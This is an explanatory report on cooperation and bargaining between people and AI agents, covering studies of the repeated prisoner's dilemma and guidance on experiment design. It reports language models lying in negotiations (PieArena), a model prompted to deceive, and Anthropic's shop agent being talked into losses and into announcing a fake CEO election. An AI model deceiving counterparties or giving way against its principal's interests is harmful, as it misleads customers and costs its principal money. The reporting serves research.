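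These differences may not all come from the players themselves. People and models each faced three machines of varying strength, but the models' games included no people. The experiment also had no games among four people, so it cannot show whether people broke agreements more readily because their partners were machines. All the models that people faced negotiated in their usual way, so the results do not show how people would respond to different concession policies.

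#### Results from machines negotiating with machines

O'Neill and colleagues changed the models' instructions in games without people. Prompting a model to propose deals that favoured itself raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%. Prompting it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. But the opponents were language models, which accept most deals. The stubborn agents of 2017 also did well against simulated partners, but they did less well against people who were willing to leave without a deal.

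*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with two language models from 2024 and a purpose-built statistical agent. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. The statistical agents proposed trades that strongly favoured themselves. Other statistical agents often rejected these proposals, but their groups still achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible gain. In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o achieved 62%.

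People and GPT-4o achieved equal results in different ways. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave the other side a large share, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People proposed more even trades and were refused more often. Since no group mixed people with machines, these results do not mean that GPT-4o would do equally well against people. Someone who noticed how much it gave away could wait for a better offer.

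Language models also lie to one another when they negotiate. In *PieArena*, models acting as judges found lie rates of about 11% for Grok 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponent tended to get a larger share. *PieArena* did not test what happens when a customer discovers the lie and can go elsewhere. A company that judges its agent only by the share it gets of each deal could reward deception without noticing.

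### Where the repeated dilemma is a good guide

Behavior in the repeated dilemma predicts behavior in negotiation best when the same two sides meet often and each can see what the other has given up. It correctly predicts that people will keep asking for more from a machine that always gives in. The results of the experiments with extortionate policies also held for the trained selfish agents, which demanded a larger share but lost much of the benefit because people refused.

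The dilemma is a worse guide to what happens within a single negotiation. In the dilemma, every defection immediately lowers the partner's score. A greedy opening demand does no harm until somebody accepts it or walks away, so a machine has less reason to punish it. This may be why the tough agents in Mell and colleagues' experiment did better. They asked for too much at first but kept conceding, and nothing was exchanged in the meantime.

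The dilemma also fixes the gain from cooperation in advance, whereas negotiators can increase it by finding trades. A machine that strictly copied concessions on each issue would earn 380 points in the phone example and miss the deal worth 520. Unless it knew the other side's priorities, it also couldn't tell whether a concession gave up anything that side valued, while players in the dilemma can see whether the other cooperated.

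In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players meet again after a defection even if they are angry, but a customer who walks out of a negotiation may never return, so the machine may have no chance to forgive or make amends. It is safer for the machine to hold firm and leave its last offer open than to walk away, because the customer can still change their mind.

### What happened in Anthropic's shop

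Customers of Anthropic's office shop could come back as often as they liked, and a concession to one could encourage others to ask. Anthropic told the shop's agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Despite this general goal, the agent gave in to individual requests for discounts and free goods.

The agent conceded too easily, but it also failed to work out what deals were worth. According to Anthropic, it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and so sold some at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. A better policy on concessions would not have helped in either case.

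For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery estimates. Anthropic considers this research step one of the most useful changes.

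The manager agent that Anthropic added was less useful. It announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could fall below a 50% margin, but it still approved most requests for leniency. The refunds and store credits that replaced discounts gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic says the shop may have started to make money despite the manager.

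Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but Anthropic made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling, which would have reduced discounts even if the agent had been as willing to give them as before.

Some of the staff moved on to misrepresentation. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for a particular option, and the agent believed it. It then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in. The haggling in Anthropic's office later slowed, partly because the staff lost interest. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop, they were still interested in haggling, and they too found ways to get free goods.

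A shop could deal with persistent customers by limiting the total value of the discounts, refunds, credits and free items it gives each of them. If the limit were 5% of what a customer had spent in the past three months, with separate rules for faulty goods, a customer who had spent $200 could get at most $10, however often they asked. The checkout software should enforce the limit, so that a customer who persuades the agent to break the rule still gets nothing extra.

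## Testing a policy with people

A policy that seems sound in theory, such as a cap on discounts, can still drive good customers away, so a designer has to test it with people. The results can be misleading if the test measures the wrong thing, differs too much from the real situation or includes too few people.

### Choosing the aim

A designer might want people to cooperate more, the two sides to gain more in total, or the gain to be shared fairly. The designer might also want to protect the machine's principal, the person or company it acts for. The best policy can depend on which of these aims the designer chooses.

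Suppose ten people each play a very long game against a machine, with the usual payoffs. Three always cooperate and two always defect. Four know the machine's policy and play whatever earns them the most. The last one cooperates until the machine gets ahead, then defects in every later round.

| Machine's policy | People's cooperation | Joint points per round | Machine's points per round | Gap between the two sides |
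|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 40% | 5.40 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 80% | 5.20 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Strongly extortionate | 70% | 4.55 | 2.91 | 1.27 |

Tit-for-tat does best on cooperation and fairness, unconditional cooperation on joint points, and extortion on the machine's own points. The averages don't show how well each policy protects the principal from abuse. Against the two people who always defect, the unconditional cooperator earns nothing, while the other two machines earn about 1 point a round.

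Someone who chooses the aim after seeing the results can make almost any policy look successful. Researchers guard against this by preregistering a study, which means recording its measures, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Harrell and Traeger's *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* also specified in advance which participants to exclude, such as those who gave suspicious answers to an open question.

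### Setting up the game

When a person plays the same machine in every round, the test includes the effects of its retaliation and forgiveness. Giving the person a new partner each round removes those effects and shows how people treat machines of that kind in general. Anwar and Georgalos combined the two designs by resetting the AI before each of the seven games and not telling it how many there were, which shows whether people change with experience. People remember how the AI behaved in earlier games, though, so the seven games are not independent tests.

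If people know which round is last, some will defect in that round however good the policy is. Anwar and Georgalos avoided this with games of random length. They drew the lengths in advance and used the same ones in every session, so no group got longer games. Makovi and colleagues told people that the game would last at most 40 rounds and stopped it after 20. That is simpler, but the researchers don't know how many more rounds people expected, so they cannot say whether cooperating was in a person's interest.

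Participants should earn or lose real money through their choices. Paying for one randomly chosen game, as Anwar and Georgalos did, gives participants a reason to take every game seriously while keeping the cost down. Their participants earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee. A prize for outscoring the machine would give people a reason to defect that most customers don't have.

The test should also pay the machine's earnings to a person, and the instructions should explain who receives them. Of the 160 earlier studies that von Schenk and colleagues examined, only nine paid a person (the programmer in two, someone uninvolved in seven). Another 14 told participants that the machine kept the money, five told them that nobody got it, and the rest gave no information. People share less with a machine when they don't know that a person benefits, so leaving this out could make a shop's policy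 look worse than it is.

Researchers should assign people to policies at random and test all the policies over the same period. Makovi and colleagues collected data for their simplest condition between December 2021 and February 2022 and for the rest between May and November 2022, so changes in who was available online could have affected comparisons between the simplest condition and the others. Tests of language-model agents also need a fixed version of the model. Anwar and Georgalos used a date-stamped version of GPT-5.2 and kept its reasoning setting the same throughout.

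### Using a real machine or a person labelled as one

People may cooperate less with a machine because they know it is a machine or because it plays differently from a person. Makovi and colleagues separated these causes by using only human players and telling some of them that their partners were machines, so a program's unusual moves could not explain any difference. But players in a group react to one another. If each gives a little less because of the label, the others see lower contributions and may cut their own, so the measured gap can exceed the label's direct effect.

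Harrell and Traeger instead used the same simple programs under both labels. Neither method can show which of two policies works better with people who know they are dealing with a machine.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Does it require deception? |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled as humans or as machines | The label's effect when partners play as people do | Yes |
| One program labelled as a human or as a machine | The label's effect under that program's policy | Yes |
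| Two programs, both labelled as machines | The policy's effect on people who know the truth | No |

A designer choosing between policies usually needs only the last comparison, and so has no need to deceive anyone.

Deception can embarrass participants when they learn the truth. Makovi and colleagues also warn that people on online platforms where deception is common may come to expect it. Participants who suspect that a supposed human is really a program will see less difference between the two labels, which will shrink the measured penalty.

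Economists generally forbid deception in experiments, while psychologists often allow it. In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed the evidence from psychology and defended the economists' rule. They found that people who have been deceived become suspicious, which probably changes how some of them decide. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Jamison and Karlan tested this by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and inviting them to a later study. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved.

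Researchers who deceive people should check whether the deception worked. Harrell and Traeger afterwards asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they thought each partner was a real person. People rated the program about 2 points lower when the researchers had called it a bot, so the label had affected what they believed. The researchers then told everyone the truth.

### Reading the log

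A problem may be visible in the order of people's moves but not in the share of rounds in which they cooperate. In this invented log, the machine plays tit-for-tat.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | D |
| Machine | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |

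The person cooperated in 8 of the 12 rounds, which looks promising. Sorting rounds 2 to 12 by what happened in the round before shows how they respond to the machine.

| Previous round | Number of cases | Person then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 6 | 3 times |
| Machine cooperated, person defected | 2 | Once |
| Machine defected, person cooperated | 2 | Twice |
| Both defected | 1 | Once |

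The person always cooperated after the machine defected, but defected half the time after mutual cooperation. Each time the two had cooperated for two rounds in a row, the person defected while the machine cooperated again. This earned the person 34 points, but steady cooperation would have earned 36. The machine's policy therefore gave them a reason to cooperate that they had not noticed or did not care about.

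Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, since a person who cooperates in three of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Combining many people's logs gives more cases, but frequent cooperators supply most of the rounds that follow mutual cooperation. A policy can therefore show a high rate of cooperation after those rounds just because uncooperative people never reached mutual cooperation. When comparing policies, researchers should start with everyone's cooperation over all rounds and use the rates after each outcome to explain a difference.

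#### Estimating which strategies people follow

Strategy frequency estimation works out what mix of strategies best fits a group's moves. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and counts how many of each person's choices match each one. The method assumes that everyone follows one strategy but makes the opposite move by mistake with probability γ. If f of a person's n choices match a strategy, the probability that someone following it would make those choices is

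(1 − γ)^f × γ^(n − f).

For each person, the method averages these probabilities over all the strategies, weighting each strategy by the share of people assumed to follow it. It then finds the shares and the value of γ that make the whole group's choices most probable.

In the log above, 8 of the person's 12 choices match unconditional cooperation, 6 match grim trigger, 6 match win-stay-lose-shift, 5 match tit-for-tat and 4 match constant defection. If γ is 0.1, each extra match makes a strategy 9 times as probable, so unconditional cooperation is 81 times as probable as grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. The method would treat someone who regularly exploits the machine as an unconditional cooperator who makes a lot of mistakes, because the person's actual strategy isn't on the list.

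Real data contain similar cases. Bland's *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* shows how many of each person's 25 choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma matched each candidate strategy. One person's choices all matched constant defection, but for another person, no strategy matched more than 13. A longer list of candidates can help, but short games don't contain enough information to tell many strategies apart. For this reason, Anwar and Georgalos considered six strategies, fewer than the 24 used in the earlier study whose design they followed.

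#### When nobody defects

Suppose both sides cooperate for ten rounds. The person's choices fit unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift perfectly, so they have the same probability under each strategy, (1 − γ)^10, where γ is the chance of departing from the strategy in a given round. If everyone in the group plays this way, the data can't show whether they all follow grim trigger or all cooperate unconditionally. This matters to a company because if its machine defected once by mistake, people following grim trigger would never cooperate with it again, while unconditional cooperators would continue as before.

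Only rounds that follow a defection can separate these strategies, and the games with chat in Anwar and Georgalos' experiment contained few of them.

A researcher can get the missing evidence by having the machine defect once, in a randomly chosen round. People's moves over the next few rounds would help show which strategy they follow. Because the planned defection changes the policy, it should be tested with a separate group of participants. The machine also must not have promised to cooperate in that round, or people might be reacting to a broken promise.

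Researchers can also ask people for their strategies directly. When Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) did this in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, most people chose constant defection, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The study also found that statistical estimation could recover these strategies fairly well from people's moves alone, but only under certain conditions.

### How many people a test needs

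Suppose half of people cooperate with the current policy in a one-shot game, and the designer hopes a new policy will raise this to 60%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two cooperation rates, the number of people needed for each policy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per policy. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A rise from 50% to 70% would need only 91 people per policy, but a rise from 50% to 55% would need about 1,560.

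Repeated games need fewer people because each person makes many choices, but the reduction is limited because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between any two choices is 0.3, then 50 rounds from one person give about as much information as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3, independent choices. Detecting the same 10-point rise in average cooperation would then take about 121 people per policy. When participants play in groups and react to one another, the researcher has to count groups instead of people.

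In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested only 30 people in Guangzhou, China. Each person played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against each of three partners described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were really GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score. People cooperated in 54.0% of rounds when told their partner was a human, 47.5% when told it was a rule-based AI and 47.7% when told it was a language model.

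Each person met all three partners, so the researchers could compare each person's behavior across partners, which made the test more sensitive than its size suggests. The standard error of each difference was still about 2.8 points, so the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 8 points or more. The differences it found were between 6 and 7 points. They were statistically significant on their own (p = 0.026 and p = 0.029), but would not be after a standard correction for three comparisons. The direction of the effect agrees with larger studies, but its size is uncertain. The evidence that the gap came mainly from men is even weaker, because only 15 men took part.

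Researchers running larger studies have not always calculated how many people they needed. Harrell and Traeger used simulated data to choose a sample of about 2,000 people for each of two experiments. Makovi and colleagues based their sample size on earlier studies and on what was practical.

### Signs that a policy is failing

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| People defect after mutual cooperation | Retaliation is too weak, too slow or too hard to notice |
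| One defection leads to many rounds of retaliation by both sides | The machine forgives too little, or nobody knows how to make peace |
| People reject offers, quit or choose another partner | The machine claims too much, or people distrust it |
| People stop cooperating when nobody is checking | They cooperated only to avoid retaliation |

People can defect after mutual cooperation out of fear as well as to exploit their partner, so a test should record their expectations, as Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues did. Harrell and Traeger's results do suggest exploitation. When a program always cooperated, cooperation fell over time among people who thought it was a bot, compared with those who thought it was human.

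Researchers can detect cycles of retaliation by counting the rounds between a defection and the next round of mutual cooperation. The average should exclude games that ended before cooperation resumed, but researchers should also report how many of those games there were. Otherwise, a policy that rarely restores cooperation could appear to restore it quickly, because the average includes only its few successes.

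A refusal is easy to miss because people who leave produce no more data. Makovi and colleagues excluded every group in which somebody dropped out, but they checked whether fines had driven people away. Only 13 people dropped out after being fined, and one of them mentioned money as the reason. A test of a shop's agent should treat a customer walking out as one of the policy's outcomes, and count what each side earns without a deal.

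A researcher can test whether cooperation depends on monitoring by hiding people's choices from the machine in some rounds and telling people beforehand which rounds those are. The researcher can also ask for two choices in each round, one that applies if the game continues and one that applies if the round is the last. People who cooperate only if the game continues are responding to what the machine might do later. Such cooperation may be enough for a shop that can check every payment, but some customers will probably stop paying if the checks stop.

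### Whether habits carry over to other people

A policy that works between a person and a machine can also affect how people treat one another afterwards. Harrell and Traeger tested this with 4,171 adults in the United States. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program labelled as a bot or as a human. The program followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or move at random. Each person then played ten rounds with another participant, whom the researchers truthfully described as human.

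People who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the new partner than people who had played with a supposed human. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. These ratios would lower a 60% chance of cooperating to about 42% and 53%.

The second experiment gives the more reliable estimate. In the first, each person's new partner had been through the same condition, so two people who had both become less cooperative could reduce each other's cooperation further. People who had met a bot were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was human. The second experiment paired people at random, which removed the problem of matched partners, and people's doubts no longer differed significantly by the label they had seen.

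The program's behaviour also affected how people treated their next partner, whichever label the program had. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating with the new partner were 1.9 times as high after tit-for-tat as after random play, and 1.6 times as high after unconditional cooperation. These benefits faded within about five rounds. People who had played with a constant defector at first cooperated about as much as those who had played with a random player, but by the fourth round they were cooperating less.

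Harrell and Traeger suggest that people feel less empathy for a bot and that this reduced empathy persists. In the second experiment, people who expected to play with a bot reported less empathy for it, and those who reported less empathy cooperated less with the next person. Adjusting for empathy reduced the effect of the bot label but did not remove it. The researchers did not vary empathy directly, so a general unwillingness to cooperate could explain part of the link between empathy and cooperation.

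The experiments had no group that played without an earlier partner, so they cannot show whether a bot makes people less cooperative or a supposed human makes them more cooperative. An agent that talks might have a different effect from these silent programs. The second stage also followed immediately, and any effect might be gone by the next day.

Carry-over also complicates tests in which each person tries several policies, because the first machine can change how that person treats the next. Researchers can avoid this by testing only one policy on each person. They can also end with a short game between two people, to see whether a policy that makes people cooperate with the machine changes how they treat each other.
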